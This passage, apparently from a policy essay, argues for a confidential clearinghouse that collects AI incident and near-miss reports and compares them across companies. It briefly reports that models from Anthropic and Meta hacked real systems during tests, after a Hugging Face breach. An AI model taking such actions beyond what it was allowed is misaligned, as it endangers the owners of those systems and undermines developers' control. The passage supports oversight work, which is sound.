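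This is more modest than the White House office that Clarke and Eddy wanted, which would have searched for threats itself. The plan focuses on what models can do, but the signs of May and June concerned what agents were already doing, so the clearinghouse would also need to accept reports of incidents and near misses.

The greatest advantage of a dedicated warning office would be that it could compare incidents across companies. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Each company might have regarded its own case as a curious accident. An office that received confidential reports of two such accidents could ask every other developer to check its tests that week, without naming the companies that reported them. Competitors are unlikely to do this for one another, particularly when one of them is about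 to sell shares.
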